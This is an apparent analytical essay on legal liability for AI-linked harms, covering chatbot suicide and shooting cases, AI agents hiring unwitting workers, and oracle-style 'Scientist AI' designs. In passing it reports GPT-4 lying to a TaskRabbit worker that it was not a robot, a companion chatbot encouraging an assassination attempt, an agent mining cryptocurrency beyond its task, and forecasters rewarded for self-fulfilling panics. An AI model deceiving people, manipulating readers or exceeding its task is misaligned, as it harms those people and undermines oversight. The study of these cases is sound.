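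The lawsuit avoids the problem by claiming negligence and defective design, neither of which requires intent to harm. Google has asked the court to dismiss it. In a July filing described in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), the company argued that nobody can sue over a "hazard" consisting of words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model. It also relied on the First Amendment. According to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026), the family had already answered that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" and that a dangerous product gains no protection by imitating human language.

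This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the complaint, which describes Gemini as lying, commanding and seducing. It makes sense as a way to win damages, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective machine regardless of intent. But making the argument means giving up any claim that Gemini used Jonathan as an instrument. If Gemini is a defective machine, it is like the bomb in the parcel bomb example, where only the sender used the courier.

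An earlier case gives the family some encouragement. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled on a suit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenage boy had used before his suicide. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she let the wrongful death claim and several others continue but dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. FIRE, a free-speech group that criticises the ruling, quotes her in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* as "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The ruling left that question open at an early stage of the case and does not bind the court in California. No ruling on Google's motion had been reported by early December 2026.

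### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and attempted murder and said they would seek the death penalty. The Florida attorney general's office says Ikner used ChatGPT while planning the attack. He allegedly asked it about weapons and when the campus would be busy. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that he also asked how Florida punishes school shooters.

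Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026, saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its policies on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff. The office later widened the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at another Florida university, because the suspect there had allegedly used ChatGPT too.

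OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters said that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She said the company had contacted the police on its own initiative and was cooperating with them.

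### Why the theory is aiding

Uthmeier relies on a Florida rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can count as a principal in it. The term is broader here than in innocent agency, because the helper need not have fired the gun or caused an innocent person to fire it.

Innocent agency would not fit the state's account. Nobody claims that ChatGPT deceived Ikner about what a shooting would do or pressed him to carry one out. If he did ask how Florida punishes school shooters, that is evidence that he knew he was planning a crime. He would then be like the carer who already wants her patient dead and asks which dose is dangerous. Under the free and informed act rule, he alone would have caused the deaths, and anyone who helped him could only be an accessory.

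A successful insanity defence would make Ikner innocent, but that alone would not make a person who answered his questions the killer. At least under the English rule, that person would also need to have intended to bring about the shooting through him.

### What a human adviser would have needed

An accessory's state of mind matters more than Uthmeier's comparison suggests. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI and criminal liability, explains that aiding and abetting in American law typically requires a deliberate act to further the crime and the purpose of seeing it succeed. Uthmeier's office mentioned neither knowledge nor purpose when it summarised the Florida rule in its announcement.

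Suppose a man at a telephone information service had answered the same questions. If he took each one as idle curiosity and never saw a pattern, he would have committed no crime. If he answered because he wanted to help bring about a massacre, he would have been an accomplice to murder. The difficult case is a man who worked out what the caller was planning but kept answering because that was his job. His knowledge alone would make him an accomplice in Washington State but not under the rule in *Beeman*.

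In practice, prosecutors would probably charge a person who realised that a caller was about to kill people and still told him what he wanted to know. Such a person would find it hard to convince a jury that he had no wish to help. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes Uthmeier as saying that his own prosecutors had told him they would charge a person on the other end of the screen with murder. That is believable if the person understood the conversation. But jurors infer a human adviser's purpose from what he must have understood, and it is not clear that they can draw the same inference about a program. By comparing the program to a person, Uthmeier assumes the guilty mind that he would have to prove.

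OpenAI's reply that the information was public is also less useful than it appears, because an accomplice's help doesn't have to make any difference, as the Law Commission's example of a murderer with two identical knives shows. A friend who looks up public information for a killer, intending to help him, is still an accomplice. Public availability matters mainly as evidence of intention, because someone who gives everyone the same ordinary facts is less likely to be trying to help a particular criminal.

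American prosecutions of companies have depended on this point. The operators of the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two of them pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx kept delivering drugs for online pharmacies after officials repeatedly warned it that the sales were illegal, but it treated these pharmacies like its other customers. The government dropped its case against the company four days into the trial. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

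Just Security draws three considerations from the contrast between Backpage and FedEx: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. The last two favour OpenAI, since an enormous number of people use ChatGPT for lawful purposes and nobody suggests that OpenAI designed it for murderers. The first is less favourable because a chatbot fits its answers to what the user has asked, whereas FedEx moved boxes without knowing much about each one. Still, Backpage's own staff edited the advertisements, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI was involved in the answers to Ikner.

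### Encouragement in R v Chail

OpenAI stresses that ChatGPT did not encourage the shooting. Encouragement was the main feature of the English case R v Chail (2023), in which a chatbot seems to have given a would-be assassin very little besides approval.

Jaswant Singh Chail was mentally ill and had long conversations with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. According to Krook, when Chail said he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise", and later assured him he could do it. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime.

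Krook thinks a human who had written Sarai's replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. English law requires very little encouragement. In R v Giannetto (1997), the Court of Appeal said that if a man announces he is going to kill his wife, answering "oh goody" can be enough. Chail's judge sentenced him as an offender despite his illness, so a human in Sarai's place would have been encouraging a guilty man rather than acting through an innocent agent.

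But a human Sarai would also have needed to intend the encouragement, at least since *Jogee*. A friend who thought Chail was playing a game and played along would have lacked that intention. There is even less reason to attribute it to a companion app that agrees with almost everything. The replies may have strengthened Chail's resolve as much as a real accomplice's would have, so the case is good evidence that a chatbot can encourage a crime, but it does not help anyone who needs to prove a guilty mind. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable and did not focus on the liability of the company behind it.

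### What the company knew

Uthmeier's subpoenas suggest he is looking for a guilty mind inside OpenAI. At a press conference in September, he asked what executives intended when designing the chatbot and how aware they were of the crimes. Policies and training materials could show that they knew some users would ask for help with violence. But that is knowledge of a general risk, like FedEx's knowledge that some pharmacies were breaking the law, and is far from wanting a particular attack to succeed.

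In a Canadian case, OpenAI had connected a particular user with violence before she carried out an attack. O'Brien reports that in June 2025 the company's abuse detection identified the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for "furtherance of violent activities", and that the company considered alerting the police. OpenAI said she later got around its ban with a second account. In February 2026 she killed eight people in British Columbia. The company's more specific knowledge makes a much stronger case for a duty to warn, but it falls far short of showing that anyone there meant to help her.

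Prosecutors could instead argue that a company killed people through its own recklessness, which would not require showing that it wanted any crime to succeed. Just Security describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its cars killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the flaw and accepted the risk to save money, but the jury acquitted. Just Security also discusses a California woman whose dogs killed a neighbour after she had ignored repeated warnings about them. The state's Supreme Court held in her case that even murder does not require an intention to harm, if the defendant was aware that her conduct endangered someone's life.

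Recklessness would fit the facts alleged in Gavalas better than those of the Florida shooting. Ford's drivers did not choose the fire, and a dog's attack is not a free and informed act. If Jonathan was as deluded as his family says, his decision was not free and informed either, so it would not break the causal link between Google's conduct and his death. Prosecutors would still have to prove that particular people at Google knew about a serious danger and disregarded it, and the alleged flags alone would not be enough. In the Florida case, a court that followed the free and informed act rule would treat the gunman's decision as the cause of the deaths, however careless OpenAI had been.

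### Civil suits and a proposed crime

Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. This claim concerns what the company told the public, so it does not require proof that anyone meant to help a gunman. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added further safety measures.

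People affected by the shooting have filed their own lawsuits. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that Reese Gourley, a student the gunman shot, is seeking compensation and punitive damages from OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss these cases. In one motion, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a later motion against three suits, it added that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

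The argument about knowledge will probably matter most. Whether OpenAI "could have known" depends on whether "OpenAI" means a person at the company or the system that processed the questions. Uthmeier has said that the questions should at least have triggered an alert to the police. The fact that no employee read this conversation is a weaker defence to negligence if OpenAI could reasonably have built a system to detect such conversations. It remains a strong defence to aiding a murder, because an employee cannot intend to help with a plan he has never heard of.

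In September, Uthmeier proposed a new law that would make this defence less useful. Companies that own, control or distribute an AI system could face criminal penalties if it "participated" in a crime. The penalties might include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and a suspension of business in Florida. He said that "a chatbot cannot be charged", but that the corporation that designed and trained it can. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office did not specify what knowledge or intention prosecutors would have to prove.

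That omission leaves open the main question of what guilty mind, if any, the law should require. A law that required someone at the company to have intended the crime would rarely apply to a case like the Florida shooting, but if the law required no guilty mind, a company could be guilty even when a user had hidden his purpose well. Krook favours strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. A narrower offence, closer to the reckless complicity that Kadish considered, could punish a company that knew its system was helping people to plan violence and unreasonably failed to act. Charging that offence would identify what the company did wrong, whereas a murder charge would require prosecutors to claim that the company wanted people to die.

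The legislature would have to approve the proposal, and WLRN reported in September that nobody had drafted it yet. The criminal investigation was also still open that month. On 29 September, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, described criminal charges against OpenAI as only a possibility, and there was no report by early December that Florida had brought any.

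## AI agents that hire unwitting people

The Florida gunman allegedly had his own plan and used a chatbot for information. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, may instead carry out a plan that the human involved knows almost nothing about. An agent with a payment card can hire someone through an online marketplace to do one harmless-looking part of a job.

### The GPT-4 worker test

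OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center were testing whether versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model said no and claimed to have a vision impairment.

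*The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller account by the testers at ARC Evals, shows how much the researchers contributed. They prompted the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it, and one of them did the typing and clicking because the model had no browser. When another CAPTCHA blocked the new account, the model proposed giving the puzzle to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that proposal with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

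The model came up with the lie itself. After the worker's question, it reasoned privately that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The worker sent the solution, but the puzzle had already expired, and the researcher stopped there. ARC found these versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) stresses how much humans helped but still treats the episode as proof that the model could manipulate people.

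The worker knew he was solving a puzzle for money, but he was wrong about who wanted it solved and why. If the account had been part of a fraud, he would have been innocent because he did not know about the fraud. Whether he thought his employer was a person or a program would not have mattered, since a worker can know that a machine hired him and still not know what the job is for.

### Errands on RentAHuman

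RentAHuman is a marketplace built for this kind of hiring. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026. An agent can search profiles by skill, location and price, post a task and pay for it. Krook quotes an early listing for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up. It adds that the agents usually work for a company or developer.

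Much less is known about the work people have done there. The Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days. Rentahuman says on its page at the investment firm Y Combinator that it has collected data for AI and robotics companies and helped run an AI-managed laundromat.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings public on 20 February. Ninety-nine came through software connections and the rest through the website. One account had posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address on the poster's own computer, which makes sense only if a program there was collecting them. But a person can also post through software, and the clearest abuses looked like the work of dishonest people who wanted, for example, accounts opened in bulk or someone to impersonate another person in job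 interviews.

Workers had little way of telling whether a human or an AI agent had posted a listing, because 300 of the 303 were labelled "human". The labels were more varied by 31 May, when YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Of these, 779 advertised a task for a worker, with 676 naming a human requester and 72 an agent or bot. The 72 came from only 20 displayed names, however, and nobody had verified the labels. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. Almost a third asked workers to prove their identity, possibly to a requester they could not identify.

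### A plan in pieces

Krook argues that an AI agent could divide a crime into individually lawful tasks and give them to people who don't know about the rest. He calls these workers innocent agents, but the term fits only some of them.

Suppose an AI agent sells farm equipment that belongs to somebody else. It hires a driver to collect the equipment and tells him that the owner has agreed. Like the buyer in McAlevy's case, the driver carries out the theft without knowing it. The AI agent also hires a photographer to take pictures for the advertisement. Taking pictures does not fit the definition of theft, so there is no criminal act of hers to attribute to anyone else. Neither worker is guilty, but a court needs the doctrine of innocent agency only to attribute the driver's act to someone else.

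Whether the hired workers are innocent depends on what they knew. An accessory must know the essential facts that make the act a crime, and Krook thinks a worker who suspects the truth and deliberately asks no questions may know enough. Dividing the work among several workers makes it less likely that any of them will have reason to suspect.

In Krook's first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to found a company and organise meetings. The user is shocked on returning. In another scenario, the user wants a crime from the start. Krook also considers a user nobody can identify, a group of users who each know only part of the plan, and a team of agents that recruits more agents, so that each worker sees only one branch.

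The easiest case is the user who wants a crime committed. Krook would convict him as an accessory or conspirator, but if the workers are innocent, there may be no guilty person whom he assisted. It is simpler to call him the principal, like a thief who programs a drone to take a wallet. If the AI agent commits a worse crime than he wanted, Krook asks whether he foresaw it as possible. Before *Jogee*, English law treated such foresight as enough to make an accessory liable, but it now treats it only as evidence of intention.

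### The missing guilty principal

There may be nobody to convict in the pyramid scheme. The workers know nothing of the scheme, and the software has no legal personality. The user wanted lawful profits, and Krook assumes that the developer did not foresee what would happen. Innocent agency transfers responsibility from the person who acted to the guilty person who used him. Catherine Michael could be convicted because she had sent the poison intending to kill, but the doctrine does not apply when there is no guilty person behind the act.

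Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. Krook cites one built by the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training, though its task did not require it. He describes the result as a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose behavior their makers cannot predict.

Krook measures the gap by assessing the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the worker in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. This overstates the problem, because five of the nine are acquittals of the software, which are not necessarily gaps in the law. A user who intended the crime is also guilty, even if the police cannot identify him. Better records of who runs which agent would help more in such cases than a new offence.

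The user in the pyramid scheme is harder to hold liable, but he may still be guilty of a crime. If he discovers the scheme and keeps taking the money, he has a guilty mind from then on. If he saw a serious risk and left the agent unsupervised, he could be guilty of a crime for which recklessness is enough. The remaining gap is mostly in cases where the crime requires intention or knowledge and every human involved was at worst careless.

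Krook thinks it is unjust to victims if nobody answers for such a crime. Yet the law accepts a similar result when a pharmacist misreads a label and a customer dies, because a death can be terrible without being a murder. A pyramid scheme differs in that it looks organised, with workers who have been recruited, paid and kept ignorant. If no human did this deliberately, the appearance of a plan probably should not change anyone's guilt, but it is a good reason to ask whether the people who deployed the agent took enough care.

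### Strict liability and its objections

Krook proposes to close the gap partly through strict liability, which doesn't require a guilty mind. He would apply it to developers, and also to users and workers for risks that have become common knowledge. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards.

For users, Krook borrows from the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for the harm it does. A user who knew that an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be responsible for the consequences. Krook acknowledges the difficulty that an agent's first serious misbehaviour may come without warning. Another difficulty is that the Act deals with compensation for damage, which takes much less to justify than a criminal conviction. Krook also accepts that the offence of bypassing safeguards could cover researchers who do this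 to find weaknesses.

He would treat developers like chemical manufacturers, which can be punished for pollution without proof of fault. The threat of punishment would encourage caution, but he concedes that people still find ways around safeguards after two decades of research. A developer could therefore take every precaution known to help and still be convicted. A more attractive suggestion is to adopt the Australian approach of systems intentionality, which looks for a company's state of mind in its policies and working practices. Florida's investigators would then not need to find a guilty mind in any one OpenAI employee. On this view, a company that released agents without testing them might be reckless, though poor testing would hardly show that it wanted a crime to happen.

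Strict liability for workers is the hardest proposal to defend because it could convict the courier who unknowingly delivers the parcel bomb. Krook warns that the police may be tempted to pursue the worker when they can identify no one else, and RentAHuman's identity checks make that a realistic worry. He also suggests a duty to take reasonable care, so that a worker would have to make enquiries before accepting a huge transfer of money at an agent's request. This is fairer because it requires only what workers are able to do.

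### The software as innocent agent

Krook treats the worker as the innocent agent, but an older proposal treats the software as one. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) set out three models of criminal liability, the first of which it called perpetration via another. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) explains that in this model the AI system is an innocent agent, like a child or an animal, and the programmer or user who directs it is the perpetrator. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* compares the model with the Australian cases in which an airline unknowingly imports drugs.

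The two accounts are compatible. If a user tells an agent to steal the farm equipment and the agent hires the driver, the user acts through both of them. Hallevy's label adds little here, since courts have never needed to call a gun or a drone innocent before convicting the person who used it. His first model also does not settle the pyramid scheme case, because that user did not direct the agent to commit a crime.

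Hallevy's second model covers crimes that were a natural and probable consequence of what a programmer or user did. But in Kingston's account, the American rule behind it applies to an accomplice who knew that some criminal scheme was under way. The user who asked for money knew of none. The third model would hold the AI system liable. Kingston thinks this might work for offences such as speeding, which require no guilty mind. Krook rejects the idea because if one copy of an agent were punished, a user could start another.

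Kingston also notes that causation is harder to prove when a system only recommends an action than when it takes one, because someone else has to act on the recommendation. An agent that hires people falls between the two, because it recruits and pays the driver itself, but the equipment moves only if he decides to take the job. Under the free and informed act rule, his decision does not break the causal chain, because he does not know that he is stealing.

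### Stand-ins for intent

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI system's behaviour as evidence without treating the system as a person. Courts would use how far the system pursued a goal as a stand-in for intent, how far it predicted consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for the standard of care. They would then graph who and what influenced the outcome, and use the graph to divide responsibility among the system's developers, the businesses that deployed it and its users.

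In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. None of the agents can be sued, and the user's request was lawful and general. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the agents and examine the human choices that shaped them.

A graph of the conversation in the GPT-4 test would trace the hiring and the false name to the researchers' prompt, and the invented disability to the model. The researchers could then not blame the model for hiring the worker. But the model's private reasoning does not show that any researcher wanted that particular lie, even though it resembles a plan to deceive.

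In the pyramid scheme, too, records might show that the agent pursued money and predicted the investors' losses, even if the user expected neither the scheme nor the losses. The stand-ins for intent and foresight describe the software, but a prosecutor needs evidence about a person. Safety features are more useful evidence because people chose to include them or leave them out, which bears directly on negligence. The proposal therefore seems more promising for civil claims than for crimes that require intent.

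### Whom people see as the cause

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested a story very like Krook's. Fifty people in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 80 and the user 42 as causes of the losses. They also blamed the AI more, by 78 to 45.

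A second study, with about 160 people, varied the instructions. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated him 82 as a cause and the AI 62, although the AI still carried it out. When he asked only for money, the AI again scored higher, by 80 to 51. The ratings changed little when the AI had also chosen the goal. The first result fits the ordinary legal view of a user who wants a crime, but in the other versions participants saw the AI, which no court can convict, as the main cause.

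Another 160 people read versions in which the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The human scored above 80 as a cause even when the AI had ordered the crime, and the AI scored below 60. This is the closest of the five studies to an agent that hires a worker, but the human knew he was hacking bank accounts. It is therefore evidence that people hold a knowing human responsible when a machine gives the order, but not of how they would judge the driver who thought the owner had agreed.

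In a fourth study, again with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. It had either ignored a warning from its own security tests or failed to run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when he had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. However, calling a company a cause is much easier than proving that anyone there had a guilty mind.

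The last study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user who asked only for money received a causal rating of 25, compared with 51 in the second study, where he gave the same instruction to a single AI system. If jurors reason the same way, a user could seem less responsible just because more pieces of software stood between him and the harm.

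## Advice-only AI and when it uses its reader

An AI agent cannot hire a driver without an account and money. Developers could withhold both and build an advice-only system, which produces answers or predictions and takes no other action. Such a system affects the world only when somebody reads an answer and acts on it.

### The oracle and its operators

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an Oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions. They considered a system far more intelligent than people, whose designers might have given it the wrong goals. Such a system could do enormous damage if it controlled machines or money. An oracle controls neither, and its operators can read each answer before deciding what to do.

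Relying on operators is also a weakness, because an oracle with a goal of its own could word its answers to get people to serve that goal, for instance by giving it more access. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An operator is normally a capable adult whom nobody is threatening, so whether her act counts as free and informed under the rule depends almost entirely on what she knows. She consults the oracle because it knows more than she does, so she is badly placed to notice what an answer omits.

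### An AI that only estimates

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a more restricted design, the Scientist AI. They think an AI becomes dangerous when it combines intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome in the world to another. An oracle has few possible actions but may still have goals. The Scientist AI is meant to have few possible actions and no goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe the idea as separating understanding from preference.

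The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true by averaging over the theories. Suppose the carer asks whether a dose would seriously harm her patient. If one theory puts the risk at 40 percent and an equally weighted one puts it at zero, she gets an estimate of 20 percent. An ordinary language model might have answered confidently based on either theory alone.

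The Scientist AI also distinguishes between the fact that someone wrote a sentence and whether the sentence is true. A person may have written it because it is true, but their motives may also explain why they wrote it. A system that imitates human text doesn't make this distinction, so it can learn to repeat people's lies.

The case for safety rests largely on Bengio and colleagues' argument that, for any consistent question, the training has a single best solution, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real network will only approximate that solution, though they expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it.

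They still take seriously the risk that the system's answers could steer people. An election forecast can change how people vote, so they suggest having a second copy of the system estimate the harm an answer might do and block it if the risk is too high. They also warn that a user could ask for tailored propaganda, or could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. In both cases a person wants the result, so a court would know whose intentions to examine.

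In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. That alone would not protect the carer, because the adviser who showed her four studies out of ten didn't lie either. The probability protects her, because it should already reflect the other six studies. The accompanying explanation is less reliable. Bengio and colleagues want short explanations that reduce uncertainty, and a short explanation has to leave things out. A user can ask for more detail about any step, but she has to know which step to ask about.

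### Answers selected for their effects

The main objection to advice-only systems is that they can act through their readers. Developers train a system to give answers that score well. If the score depends on what readers do afterwards, training favours answers that lead readers to act in ways that raise the score, whether or not anyone planned this. For example, if a developer rewards sales, the system will learn to write the kinds of answers that made people buy.

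Bengio and colleagues accept that one can regard even a question-answering oracle as an agent that affects its surroundings indirectly. They are also wary of a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, because it might do so by making the world more predictable.

The Scientist AI proposal changes what training rewards. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after it gives an answer affects its score. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this consequence-invariant training, meaning that the system can forecast how an action would change the world but is not rewarded for causing the change. The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* page records the counterargument that picking the correct belief from many wrong ones is itself a process with a goal. That is true, but the system can reach this goal without the reader doing anything.

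A hidden aim could still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely because their world model starts by assigning higher probability to shorter theories, so ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a hidden aim would make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the start. Bengio has also argued that predictors with their own aims make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. But training can still be likely to produce a rare kind of predictor if it favours that kind, so rarity makes a hidden aim unlikely only if consequence-invariance works.

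### Forecasts that make themselves true

Rewarding a system for accuracy can itself give it an incentive to influence people. Suppose depositors read a system's forecast of whether their bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50 percent, they stay calm and the real chance of failure is 10 percent. If it is above 50 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 99 percent. The system can correctly forecast either 10 or 99 percent, because each figure is right once depositors read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a forecast self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if it matches what the forecaster believes given that the forecast has been made.

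A common way to score forecasts counts a failure as 1 and survival as 0, and penalises the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. The average penalty is 0.09 for the forecast of 10 percent and about 0.01 for the forecast of 99 percent. A system that is scored after its forecast is published therefore gets a better score by announcing 99 percent and ruining the bank. The depositors would have been right to believe that their bank was about to fail, but they wouldn't have known that it would probably have survived if the system had announced 10 percent.

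A false forecast can even score better than an honest one. Suppose the chance of failure is instead 30 percent plus half of whatever the forecast says. The honest forecast is 60 percent, with an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing 100 percent raises the real chance to 80 percent but lowers the average penalty to 0.20. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* develops scoring rules that reduce such exaggeration for yes-or-no questions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition between predictors. If each one earns its own score minus its rival's, a more predictable bank helps both equally, so neither gains by causing a panic.

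In 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that building honesty into AI would make it safe. The bank example is a problem for the simplest version of that claim, because a forecast of 99 percent is also honest. The fuller proposal lets a user ask instead how likely the bank is to fail if the system's output is deleted before anyone reads it. The depositors would then stay calm, so the only correct answer is 10 percent.

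The drawback of this remedy is that the answer describes a world in which nobody has read it. A forecast of a traffic jam made on that assumption will be wrong if drivers read it and take another road. Bengio and colleagues add that if the assumption contradicts everything the system has learned, any number could count as correct. The reply to the objection still seems to succeed for a system whose score never depends on what its readers do, but it fails for one that learns from the results of its own published forecasts.

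LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI, has since tried to make the argument rigorous. In July, its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case. The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues separately for accuracy and for safety, and makes consequence-invariance part of the case for safety. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said the system was still being built and was meant to serve as a guardrail for other AI.

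### Four marks of manipulation

Most advisers that people use today are not Scientist AIs, and their training often does depend on how people respond. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, asked when the influence of such a system amounts to manipulation, even if its designers did not want it. They found that definitions draw on four marks:

- Incentive: influencing people would increase the system's reward during training.
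- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person does not know how the system is trying to change what they believe, want or do.
- Harm: on one account, the person would have been better off without the system's action.

Each mark has problems. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but lack the ability. Without the mark of intent, a system that misled someone once while trying out random answers would count as a manipulator. Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, which is hard to establish for beliefs that change all the time. A program that teaches mathematics is also meant to change what its pupils believe.

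Covertness is the most disputed element of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden. This seems right, because the carer can see the adviser playing on her guilt, yet he has not coerced her in the sense Carroll and colleagues adopt, since refusing is still an acceptable option for her.

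### A test for intention

Of the four marks, intent matters most to whether one party is using another, but it is hard to establish in a program. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

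In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

The formal version compares two policies, or rules for choosing what to do. Write π for the policy the system follows, π′ for an alternative, U for its reward, and E for an average over everything that might happen. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which we guarantee them. The central condition is then:

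E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it)

The left side is the reward the system gets now. The right side is the reward it would get from the alternative if the outcomes in Y were already guaranteed. If the right side is at least as large, the system had no reason to prefer π except to bring those outcomes about. Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects and results that would have happened anyway.

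### The adviser and a hundred buyers

Suppose an adviser earns a reward of 1 if the reader buys a product and 0 otherwise. A balanced answer leads to a sale 30 percent of the time, and a selective answer, which contains only true statements but leaves out the drawbacks, leads to one 70 percent of the time. The selective answer earns more on average, so the adviser gives it. If the sale were already guaranteed, both answers would earn 1 and the adviser would have no reason to prefer the selective one, so by this test it intends the sale.

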